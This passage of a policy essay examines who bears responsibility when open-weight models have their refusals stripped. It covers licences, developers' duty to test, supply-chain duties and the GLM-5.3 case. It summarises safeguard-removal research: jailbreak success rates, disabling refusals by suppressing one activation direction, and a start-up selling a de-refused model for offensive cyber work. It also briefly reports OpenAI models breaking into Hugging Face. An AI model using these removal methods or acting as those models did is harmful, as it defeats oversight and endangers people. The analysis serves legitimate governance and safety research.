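Most developers use a standard software licence that leaves little room for restrictions. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the models had a permissive licence, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work, and none of its conditions for redistribution concerns how people use it. A developer who publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and then posts a list of forbidden uses is trying to take back permission it has already given. Permissive licences usually disclaim liability, so the developer passes on the legal risk without restricting anyone's conduct.

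Alibaba publishes its use policy for Qwen on a separate web page. Its models made up 19.2% of the sample, nearly all under Apache 2.0, and counting that policy would raise the share of models with a use policy to about 40%. Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, and someone who downloads Qwen may never learn that it exists.

A custom licence avoids this conflict, but may still be hard to enforce. Software licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author. Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely than ordinary code to qualify. Without copyright, a developer would have to rely on contract law, which generally requires the other side to agree to the terms. US courts have often refused to enforce terms that a website merely links to. If B reposted A's model without its licence, C would never have agreed to A's terms.

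It is also hard to hold C responsible for checking a model if C cannot find out what B did. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely explain in a consistent way how other models shaped a model's safety behaviour. They found safety information for 75.2% of the models, but this probably overstates how much a deployer can learn, because their search terms included common words such as "capabilities" and "environment", and many of the warnings they found were too general to test. More popular models were no better documented. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that each modifier would update after testing the new version, and a revised Apache licence with a use policy attached.

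### Modifiers beyond reach

The best-known test of a use policy came from China. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) reported that research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built ChatBIT, a tool for potential military applications, on Meta's Llama. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, the researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight version of Llama on military conversations. They did not specify in their paper exactly what the tool was for.

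Meta said military use broke its terms, but it could not take back the weights. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the case as a reason to watch military uses of open models more closely and notes that enforcing Meta's ban "remains a challenge". Özcan and colleagues conclude that access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions on their use.

The terms did not stop the researchers, even though they had described their work in academic papers and Meta did not have to track down an anonymous account. An anonymous modifier with no money, as B may be, would be even harder to hold responsible. Governments have stronger tools than a private licence, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that even export controls work only at certain chokepoints once a developer has published the weights.

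When a modifier cannot be made to pay, somebody else bears the loss. Suppose a court awards D $1 million and finds B 60% at fault, C 30% and A 10%. Under joint and several liability, D could collect the full amount from A or C, who would then have to pursue the others for their shares. a16z wants several liability only, under which each party pays its own share. This is fairer to A and C, but if nobody can find B, D would receive $400,000 and lose the other $600,000.

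### What existing law can reach

Supporters can reply that holding someone responsible for most commercial use does not require finding someone like B, because a company that sells a service has a name, customers and usually some money. a16z argues that existing law already applies to people who use AI to commit fraud, violate civil rights or deceive consumers, and that using AI does not excuse negligence. It accepts that liability rules become "paper tigers" unless enforcement agencies have enough money and expertise.

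The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a 2025 analysis of a state bill that a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system could not escape liability by arguing that the AI had caused the harm autonomously. Under such a rule, C could not blame the model for the figure it gave D. The rule would also apply to A and B.

Under existing law, modifiers and deployers are not the only possible defendants. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that negligence should be the main basis for developers' liability too. Some US senators from both parties want to go further. This autumn they pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

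The reply is strongest for firms like C, which chose the market and could have tested the app before selling it. Many such firms may not be doing this testing. Maor (2026) warns in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations are adopting open-weight models for their lower cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks. A clear legal duty would give firms a reason to test their products before selling them.

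A duty on deployers does much less to restrain people who run altered models at home. They have no customers to protect or business to lose, and often nobody else can see what they ask the model. Criminal law still applies to them, but the police would usually have to discover the harm and then trace it to the person responsible.

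## The case for holding the releasing developer responsible

The developer acts before any modifier or deployer, and it is usually easier to find than someone like B. The case for holding it responsible is that it can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, it cannot take the weights back once it publishes them, and until then it controls who can test or change the model. These points give the developer a strong reason to take care, but it is less clear that they oblige it to pay for what strangers do later.

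### Foreseeable removal

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and so caused an injury, as the legal website Lawfare explains. Courts ask what the defendant could have foreseen, but they don't require it to have foreseen everything. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) gives the example of a 1949 American case in which a burning rat set off a petrol explosion. The court imposed liability even though nobody could have predicted the rat, because an explosion was the kind of accident that petrol causes.

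By the same reasoning, Firm A only needed to foresee that people would remove the model's refusals and that someone might then be harmed by following advice the original model would have withheld. It did not need to foresee B or the health app.

A could reply that B's decision broke the chain of causation between A's release and D's injury, a defence that works best when the later act was hard to foresee. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that American product liability law generally does not hold manufacturers liable for misuse or alteration that they could not reasonably have foreseen. The removal of safeguards from open weights is easy to foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a developer that blames a user for jailbreaking its model, which means getting past the safeguards. The developer would have to prove who the user was and that the user did it, and possibly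 that its own safeguards were sufficient. If B is anonymous, A might be unable to prove even the first of these.

What counts as foreseeable also changes as people learn more. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) discusses a catastrophe caused by a model that an unknown person had fine-tuned and passed on. The paper predicted that this person would be liable under the law then proposed in the European Union, and that the original developer probably would not. It argued that this division of liability might have been reasonable before anyone knew how easily people could alter even very large models, but no longer was.

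A developer that could foresee the harm is negligent only if it also did something that a careful developer would have avoided. A company that makes kitchen knives can foresee stabbings, but we don't expect it to compensate the victims. Whether a careful developer would have avoided a release depends on how serious the likely harm is, how burdensome it would be to prevent, and the marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. If B could have downloaded an equally good model with no refusals from somebody else, A's release made little difference to D.

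### Release as a one-way decision

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. If it delays a harmless model for three months, people lose three months of benefits, but if it publishes a dangerous one, the danger lasts as long as people keep copies. A developer that is unsure which kind it has therefore has a good reason to wait and find out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar point, that irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important.

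The fact that a developer can't recall a released model makes a mistaken release more serious, but it doesn't show that any particular release is a mistake. A publisher can't recall every copy of a chemistry textbook either, and few people think it should have to pay damages when a reader makes a bomb. The inability to recall a model also matters less once similar models are available, because withholding one more then achieves very little.

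### The period before release

Until A publishes the model, it decides what goes into the training data, how large the model will be and who may examine it. Outsiders can test the model after its release, and may well do it better than A, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

The developer controls only the decisions made before release. C could still have tested its app before selling it. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay from July 2026, criticizes much of the debate over open weights for treating the decision to release as the only one that counts.

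A also had less power to help D than the argument suggests. Every packet of painkillers gives the maximum dose, and a model without information about overdoses would be of little use to a doctor. No sensible test would have led A to withhold a model because it contained this information. The argument is much stronger for rare abilities with catastrophic uses, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Few legitimate users need that help, and a single success could kill a great many people.

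### Liability or a duty to test

The developer controls the model before release and cannot recall it afterward, and these two facts are enough to support a duty to test. Someone should find out what people could make the model do while there is still time to act on the findings, and only the developer can run these tests or let others run them.

To hold A liable, D would also have to show that A was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the injury. If A had run no tests, or had seen an alarming result and published anyway, its ability to foresee the removal would count heavily against it. But if A had tested the altered model properly and found that it added little to existing tools, the three premises would not justify making it pay. Making A pay however careful it had been, which lawyers call strict liability, would require a further argument, perhaps that those who profit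 from a release should bear its costs. A company that gives its model away cannot raise its price to cover future claims, as a seller can, although it may profit in other ways.

Developers who give their models away should still be held responsible for carelessness. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi rejects the assumption that open-source developers are immune from liability, and compares that assumption to a discredited legal theory that once protected charities.

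The threat of liability could discourage testing. Ramakrishnan, who favours negligence claims against developers, warns that possible lawsuits give them a reason not to investigate or disclose risks they do not yet understand. A company that runs no tests has no damaging results that could be used against it in court. Ramakrishnan therefore considers liability after harm occurs inadequate by itself and argues for regulation beforehand.

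A compulsory test would remove the advantage of not knowing. It would also give courts a benchmark for a developer's conduct, which they now lack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), finds no precedent on whether a developer is negligent if its open-weight model later enables a large attack. If testing became normal, a developer that skipped it would struggle to show that it had taken care, while one that did it well might have a defence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites the *Bolam* case, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that responsible colleagues accept, as long as the practice is logical.

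### Amodei's call for testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this argument and asks for testing. He said so in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic had not signed that month's joint letter, and some people had accused it of wanting a ban.

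Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He was concerned about models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought such models were potentially riskier if their weights were open, because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

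He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable ones. The tests would show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.

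The statement does not call for developers to be liable for what modifiers do. Anthropic's earlier proposals don't either, although they would give governments considerable power. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared advanced models to aircraft and argued that governments should be able to block models that fail external testing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), also from June, adds that passing the tests should not protect a developer from claims under existing state law, so any right D has to sue A would remain unchanged.

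Parts of that framework fit hosted models better than open ones. A government agency could act if a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards working. An open-weight model should not be tested in that form, because users can switch the safeguards off. In extreme cases the agency could also require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, but a developer that had published the weights could not comply.

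Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells access to closed models. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, cites a Bloomberg report that the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion as it prepared to go public. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, calls Anthropic's strategy regulatory capture, meaning the use of rules to shut out competitors. The headline of Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) goes on to claim that the company just wants to ban everything that makes those models good.

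Amodei admitted in his statement that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was ever his aim. His motives matter less than who would set the standard and whom it would burden. The tests would also cover Anthropic's own models, but Mishcon de Reya points out that a rich lab can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team. The firm thinks the right structure is a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers, and that AI companies should not set the threshold alone.

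### A framework from an open-weight developer

In November 2026 Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, which publishes its own model weights, endorsed a similar approach. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework's recommendations apply only to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the most advanced models.

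They recommend that a developer judge a model by what someone with ample resources could get it to do after modifying it. Ordinary users may lack the skill or computing power to alter a large model, but they don't need either if a professional team removes the safeguards and posts the result. B did this with A's model, and C only had to download the result. A developer that tested only what an average user could do alone would therefore underestimate the risk.

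This leads Tse and colleagues to set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Suppose a test scores dangerous ability out of 100, and extra precautions begin at 70. A model that scores 55 with its safeguards on could run as a hosted service without the extra precautions. But if a well-resourced team could raise the score to 75 by altering the weights, an open release would need those precautions, even though the published version would still score 55. The developer also lacks control over the model after release, which is a further reason for caution.

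These numbers are only an illustration. Tse and colleagues give no numbers. They recommend judging four things together: the setting in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. They also recommend measuring marginal risk against existing tools. The developer then puts the release in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
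|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after malicious modification | Publish the weights, with documentation and ways to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable if the developer and hosts take extra measures | Restrict access or widen it in stages |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a limit for a field such as biological weapons | Suspend or postpone release and reassess |

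The yellow zone differs most from the usual practice for hosted models. Precautions there, such as identity checks and filters, work only while the developer keeps the weights, so for an open-weight developer "yellow" mostly means not yet publishing them to everyone. The developer might first give vetted researchers access, then offer the model as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if the results are good. Z.AI had taken roughly this route with its GLM-5.3 model that August.

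Z.AI's involvement makes it harder to dismiss testing before release as a scheme by closed-model companies. But the framework is voluntary, and two developers could use it and reach different decisions about the same model. Özcan and colleagues write that when each company makes such decisions for itself, one developer can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Tse and colleagues also do not assign liability, calling it "an open question" who bears responsibility when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

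### Objections to a duty on developers

The common objection that developers can't control strangers is a good argument against making A answer for everything B does, but a much weaker one against a duty to test, which A can complete before B has the model. The 2023 paper on releasing weights quotes policy analysts who opposed liability because developers "cannot realistically monitor for and prevent misuse" after release. Staged release lets the developer keep control for longer and watch how the first users behave. Below the capability threshold, the developer would not have to predict what strangers might do.

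*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because customers have also used fine-tuning services to undo the safeguards of closed models. It proposes product liability for those who deploy modified models. Yet it also lists safety evaluation before release among its remedies, and a test that covers open and closed models, as Amodei proposes, would address the weakness in both. Mishcon de Reya gives another reason to include closed models. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were closed, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their refusals for an experiment.

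The cost to small laboratories is a more serious problem. Worst-case testing requires specialists and computing power, and a university group may have little of either. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train a model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Tse and colleagues would ask only for simplified evaluation of models well below the frontier.

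These limits would spare most laboratories, but a threshold based on money can miss a dangerous model from a small company. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed to train such a model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may then make sense. But a developer has to do some testing to learn whether its model crosses that threshold. The burden would stay small if every model took a cheap screening test and only those that did worryingly well took the full examination. Anthropic also suggests public funding for independent evaluators. Even with exemptions, some companies may object. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether the $500 million limits in existing proposals free them from the burden of compliance.

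Some critics fear that strict duties would end open release and leave a few companies in control of AI. Kahn quotes Sacks's reply to Amodei that AI is "too powerful to centralize". Sacks also predicts that there would be long queues for approval and that American companies would be at a disadvantage because China would not adopt the same rules. The concern about concentration has support outside the industry. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency, reported that open weights take control of the AI market away from a few large developers, though it also saw a risk that nobody would be clearly accountable for harm.

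*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that open weights only shift power to whoever has the most chips, and that good rules can leave room for open weights. The first claim is too dismissive. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a hospital or a small firm gains real independence from having its own copy. The second is more persuasive if the threshold is high enough, because most open-weight models would then be exempt and those in the yellow zone might arrive months late. Staged release still has a drawback, since the developer chooses who gets early access and poorer institutions may wait longest. An unlimited duty to pay for strangers' misuse would threaten open release much more, because no amount of testing would let a developer know what it might owe.

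China is the harder part of Sacks's objection, because a test that only American developers had to pass would not stop anyone from downloading a dangerous model made elsewhere. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Z.AI's work with Concordia AI shows that at least one Chinese developer accepts the principle, but Z.AI has promised nothing that a regulator could enforce.

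## The case for dividing responsibility by control

A duty to test would require Firm A to examine its model before publishing it, but it would not cover B, who removed the refusals, or C, who sold the result. Duties on modifiers and deployers alone would leave out Firm A, the only party that could have stopped the release. A third view is therefore that each party should be responsible for what it could foresee and change. Its supporters want to avoid the familiar outcome in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody answers for it.

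### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Faulty software was one cause, but the manufacturer had also tested the software poorly and left out hardware safety locks used in earlier machines. The operators saw unexplained error messages so often that they had learned to carry on despite them.

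Nissenbaum pointed out that the person who acts last, here the operator at the keyboard, is often not the one who made the important decisions. Each participant has a partial excuse, and an inquiry may accept them all. She still wanted people to presume that someone is accountable unless a careful inquiry shows otherwise.

She described three other obstacles. People accept bugs as a fact of life, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

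In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Moss, Laufer and Nissenbaum found all four obstacles in machine learning. More people are involved than before, because different people may collect the data, write the shared software, train a model and adapt it. Errors are also harder to call faults, because people expect a model that learns from data to be wrong some of the time. If Firm A's original model would already have answered one dangerous medical question in fifty, C could say that D was unlucky and that B's changes made no difference to this answer.

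That excuse is easier to check for an open-weight model than for a hosted one that its developer has since replaced. A's original is still available, so an investigator can put D's question to it and to B's version several hundred times each and compare the answers. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which it argues nobody can achieve accountability, including the difficulty of tracing causes through AI systems. This is too pessimistic for D's case, as long as somebody recorded which model B started from.

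### How engineers pass responsibility along

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, open-source projects and universities about the responsible AI guidelines that many organisations publish. These guidelines ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often felt that they lacked the power and the ability to address such questions, or that doing so was somebody else's job.

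Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from ready-made parts. An engineer who makes a general-purpose part may not know what product it will end up in, and so regards its use as the customer's responsibility. The engineer who builds the product may assume the part's maker has dealt with any problems. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says that, as a result, people take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

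Interviews with 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is, or whether engineers behave as they say they do. The study also covered AI work in general, not the removal of safeguards. But interviews are a good way to learn how people justify what they do, and these suggest that the division of labour can make passing responsibility to others seem reasonable even to engineers who mean well.

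The finding is a problem for the view that responsibility should follow control, because the engineers were already applying a version of that view but defined their control very narrowly. Widder and Nafus prefer the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability", which asks people to answer for their part from their own position in the chain, including their relations with others in it. An engineer at Firm A cannot inspect C's app but can tell everyone who downloads the model how it behaves without its guard.

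Cobbe, Veale and Singh looked at organisations instead of individual engineers in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). They argue that what an AI system does often depends on several organisations that work together and pass data between them. Each may know its immediate suppliers and customers but little about anyone further away, a limit they call the accountability horizon. Many of the systems they discuss are online services. The suppliers of these services keep running them and could find out more about how customers use them, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use the model once they download it.

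Deployers, in turn, have limited knowledge of the systems their suppliers build. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why they may not know a system's risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. Suppliers may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of parts and appear only when someone uses the finished system.

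### What each party would owe

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility by "each actor's contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". The organisation using the system would still bear the main responsibility, but regulators would look more closely at what its suppliers did. In D's case, C would be mainly responsible, and A and B would have duties of their own.

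The framework that Z.AI and Concordia AI published in November 2026 takes a similar approach. Tse and colleagues write that a developer's internal controls "do not travel with the weights", so modifiers, hosts and deployers each need procedures suited to their role. Applied to removable safeguards, the principle would give them roughly these duties:

| Party | What it controls | What it would owe |
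|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, the decision to release, and the information published with the weights | Test what a skilled modifier could make the model do, delay or limit a risky release, and explain known weaknesses |
| Host | Which files it stores, who can download them, and what their pages show | Link derivatives to their originals, act on credible reports, and restrict access to the most dangerous models |
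| Modifier | The changes it makes and how it describes them | Test the model again, state which safeguards are weaker or gone, and pass on earlier warnings |
| Deployer | The product, its customers and any guard model | Test the product as people will use it, add suitable safeguards, watch for misuse, and stop the service if necessary |

One party's duty does not reduce another's. B's decision to remove the refusals does not make A's testing less necessary, and A's failure to test would not excuse C from testing the app. Several parties can each fail completely at their own task, even though a court that awards compensation may have to divide it into percentages.

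Responsibility depends as much on what a party could foresee as on what it could change. The firm that fine-tuned a model on medical notes accidentally weakened the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again after any material change. If modifiers had a duty to do the same, the firm would be at fault for skipping the test, though much less than B, who removed the refusals deliberately.

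A developer has no control over a model once the weights are public, but it chose to publish them. The fair way to judge its conduct is therefore by what it knew just before publication.

### GLM-5.3

The principle can be applied to a real chain of responsibility in Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 the company announced the model and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safety controls. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

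KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Three days later a start-up in Palo Alto, California, launched its own version without many of the usual safeguards. According to Wright's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026), the start-up advertised it for "offensive cyber" and other work that most models refuse. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, complained that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

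Z.AI knew a good deal about the danger. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on real software flaws, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The only other models in the comparison to score above 40 were two closed American ones. This suggests a substantial marginal risk, because people could not get the same ability from another open-weight model in the comparison. Z.AI says in the card that the model's cyber skills "developed faster than we expected", but their growth cannot have been a complete surprise, since Z.AI had, according to Axios, deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise.

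Z.AI could also foresee that people would remove the safeguards. In July, the US standards agency NIST (2026) said in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run open-weight models themselves can get around the safeguards. Z.AI acknowledged at the August launch that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3.

The developer controlled the timing and terms of the release. Its two-week delay was a greater precaution than many developers take and gave its partners some time to prepare, but it was temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. The card released with the weights explains how to run GLM-5.3 locally but gives deployers no advice on preventing misuse.

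Z.AI also gave permission for almost any later use. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence lets people modify the model and sell the result. A company that offers the model as a service must meet an extra condition only if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over twelve months. That condition is very unlikely to have applied to a start-up founded the year before.

The start-up knew exactly which safeguards it wanted to remove, because their absence was its selling point. A spokesperson told Wright that its models would not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, so the company could presumably block other subjects too. Because it sold access, it could also find out who its customers were and close their accounts. It therefore had most of the powers that Z.AI had given up.

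How much difference its changes made depends partly on how well the original model's safeguards worked. Anthropic tested that model, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and the attacks were simulated, but the result fits an earlier finding by the safety organisation SaferAI that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

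So a skilled attacker may have gained little from the start-up's version. Less skilled customers could have gained more, because they no longer needed a technique for getting past the refusals. The start-up also offered the altered model as a product, which made it available to people without the hardware to run the original. KIberblick calls the requirements for running GLM-5.3 brutal and gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum.

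Z.AI is responsible for how its weak safeguards affect ordinary users of the original model. Stronger refusal training would probably have made little difference to the start-up, which would have tried to remove that too. Z.AI's responsibility for the altered product comes from its decision to publish weights with these abilities. The start-up is responsible for removing the refusals and for how it sells the result.

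Hugging Face had much less control over the outcome. It could have declined to host the weights or asked Z.AI to limit access to them, and Z.AI's own warning was a reason to consider either step, but it could not see what the start-up did with its copy. It also had some reason to value Z.AI's models, since it had used one of them, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in.

Wright does not report any attack that used the altered model, so there is no known injury to compensate yet. The companies could still owe an explanation, but it is unclear to whom. Wright notes that the federal government's voluntary safety checks, announced in August, exempted open-source models. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, this knowledge and control does little to make the companies accountable until some forum can question them and impose consequences.

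### When everyone has an excuse

Critics fear that dividing responsibility will leave no one responsible. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how AI supply chains create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. If someone used the altered GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital, each company involved could truthfully defend itself. Z.AI could say that it had tested the model and warned people about it. The start-up could say that Z.AI had created the dangerous ability and that a customer had misused it. Hugging Face could say that it had only stored a file.

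Clear duties would rule out some of these excuses. The start-up could not escape a duty to monitor its customers by pointing out that Z.AI had trained the model. Regulators already enforce narrow duties of this kind in other industries. In 2024 an American political consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice in calls to voters. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, paid a $1 million penalty. Lingo had not made the recording, but it had vouched, without checking properly, that the callers had the right to use their number.

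Responsibility is harder to divide when everybody behaves reasonably. Suppose A's model answers 2% of dangerous medical requests, which A considers low enough to publish the model. A careful modifier improves the model's medical knowledge, finds that the rate has risen to 10%, and says so clearly. C adds a guard that blocks four fifths of the harmful answers, bringing the rate back to 2%. A customer who receives one of the remaining answers may be badly hurt even though no one in the chain has obviously been careless.

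Joint and several liability would not help that customer if it applied only to parties at fault. It would help D, because C would bear the risk of not finding B. This departs from the principle that responsibility follows control, because C might pay more than its share. But C chose an undocumented model and sold it to the public, so it is fairer for C than for D to bear that loss. The case for making A pay the whole award is weaker if A's fault was small, and there is no case if A met its duties.

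Compensation for the customer hurt without anyone's carelessness would have to come from strict liability or insurance. Nissenbaum supported strict liability for some software, partly because it would give producers a strong reason to take care. A company like C could insure itself and include the cost in its prices, which a volunteer who gives a model away cannot do.

Parties might also try to avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. C might prefer not to ask what B had changed, since ignorance would look like a defence, so the principle has to cover what a party *could* have foreseen. Provenance records, which show where a model came from and who changed it, would make such ignorance harder to excuse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, including the underlying model. It adds that recording a company as the owner of the finished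 system should not make the company responsible for layers it cannot control.

B would not volunteer for such a register. Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights, or put a hidden mark in the weights that survives some changes. Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but think they still make anonymous misuse harder. A simpler rule would require a company that sells a product built on a model of unknown origin to test it as if all its safeguards were gone. This would work even if someone had hidden the model's origin. C could still use B's model but could not rely on A's safety results.

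### What hosts can reasonably do

Hosts are obvious candidates for some of these duties because they deal with both the developer and the people who download its models. Tse and colleagues describe hosts and deployers as the main remaining points of control after release, and say they can check identities and monitor use. But a host's monitoring mostly ends with the download. It can record who downloaded a model and when, but it cannot see what that person later asks the model.

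The number of models also makes it hard for hosts to review them all. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face held more than 200,000 text-generation models. At one hour each, 100 people working full time would need a year to review them, not counting new uploads. A serious test of dangerous abilities would take far longer than an hour. If the law made hosts liable for every harmful file, they would have a strong incentive to delete anything doubtful, including models that security researchers need.

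A host can help without reviewing every model. It could focus on derivatives of the few models that developers or governments have identified as especially dangerous, and review others when someone makes a credible complaint. It could also require modifiers to keep the original model's warnings. When a developer publishes a corrected version, the host could notify everyone who downloaded the old one while logged in, though it could not make them switch.

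Hugging Face already has some of the necessary tools. Its page for GLM-5.3 links to 3 fine-tuned models and 37 quantised ones, which are compressed to run on smaller machines. These links help people trace derivatives, but they depend largely on what uploaders declare. The site has also long let a model's owner approve each person who asks to download it. That works well when the developer is cautious, but it does little to restrain B, who would own the altered version and could leave it open to everyone.

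The company's content policy has long barred illegal and abusive material, and the company sometimes acts against a whole model. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. But it has also hosted many models that their makers advertise as rarely refusing requests. Such models have legitimate uses, since a hospital or a security firm may need answers that a general chatbot would withhold. A requirement to label missing safeguards would preserve those uses and warn deployers like C.

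Any such policy would work only on the sites that adopted it. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on an original model often don't carry over to the derivatives people upload, and an uploader who dislikes one host's rules can try another. The Palo Alto start-up would not have needed a host for its altered version, because it could have downloaded the original once and sold access to the altered version through its own service. It would then have had the duties of both a modifier and a deployer.

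## Is safety a separate part of a trained model?

The Palo Alto start-up removed GLM-5.3's refusals and still had a capable model to sell. This makes refusal training look like an optional part, much like Stable Diffusion's filter. Researchers have looked inside trained models to check this, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that refusals depend on a very small part of a model, while others found that safety is mixed up with everything else the model has learned.

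Researchers have looked at a model's weights, which stay the same from one request to the next, and its activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that its layers produce for each token.

### Evidence that refusals are concentrated

In 2024 Wei and colleagues traced safe behaviour to about 3% of a model's weights, according to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026). But *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that keeping those weights fixed during fine-tuning was not enough to keep the model safe. This suggests that those weights did not contain all of the model's safety.

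In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the activations instead. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across the list of activations, such as raising one number slightly and lowering another a lot. They found one direction in each chat model that controlled refusals. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but complied with many more when the researchers suppressed this direction. When the researchers strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too.

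Also in 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a response. A model that starts to comply with a harmful request is therefore likely to continue.

This evidence shows that people can disable refusals by disturbing a small part of a model, but not that everything the model has learned about safety is in one place. Zong and colleagues tested this more directly by copying weights from a model with extra safety training into the same positions in the model it was made from. If safety were in one part of the weights, copying that part should have transferred the refusals.

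Each layer of a language model has attention weights, which bring in information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) weights, which then process each token separately. Zong and colleagues chose 100 harmful requests that the safer model refused and the original answered. The original refused 61 of them when given all the safer model's MLP weights, but only 8 when given the safer model's attention weights.

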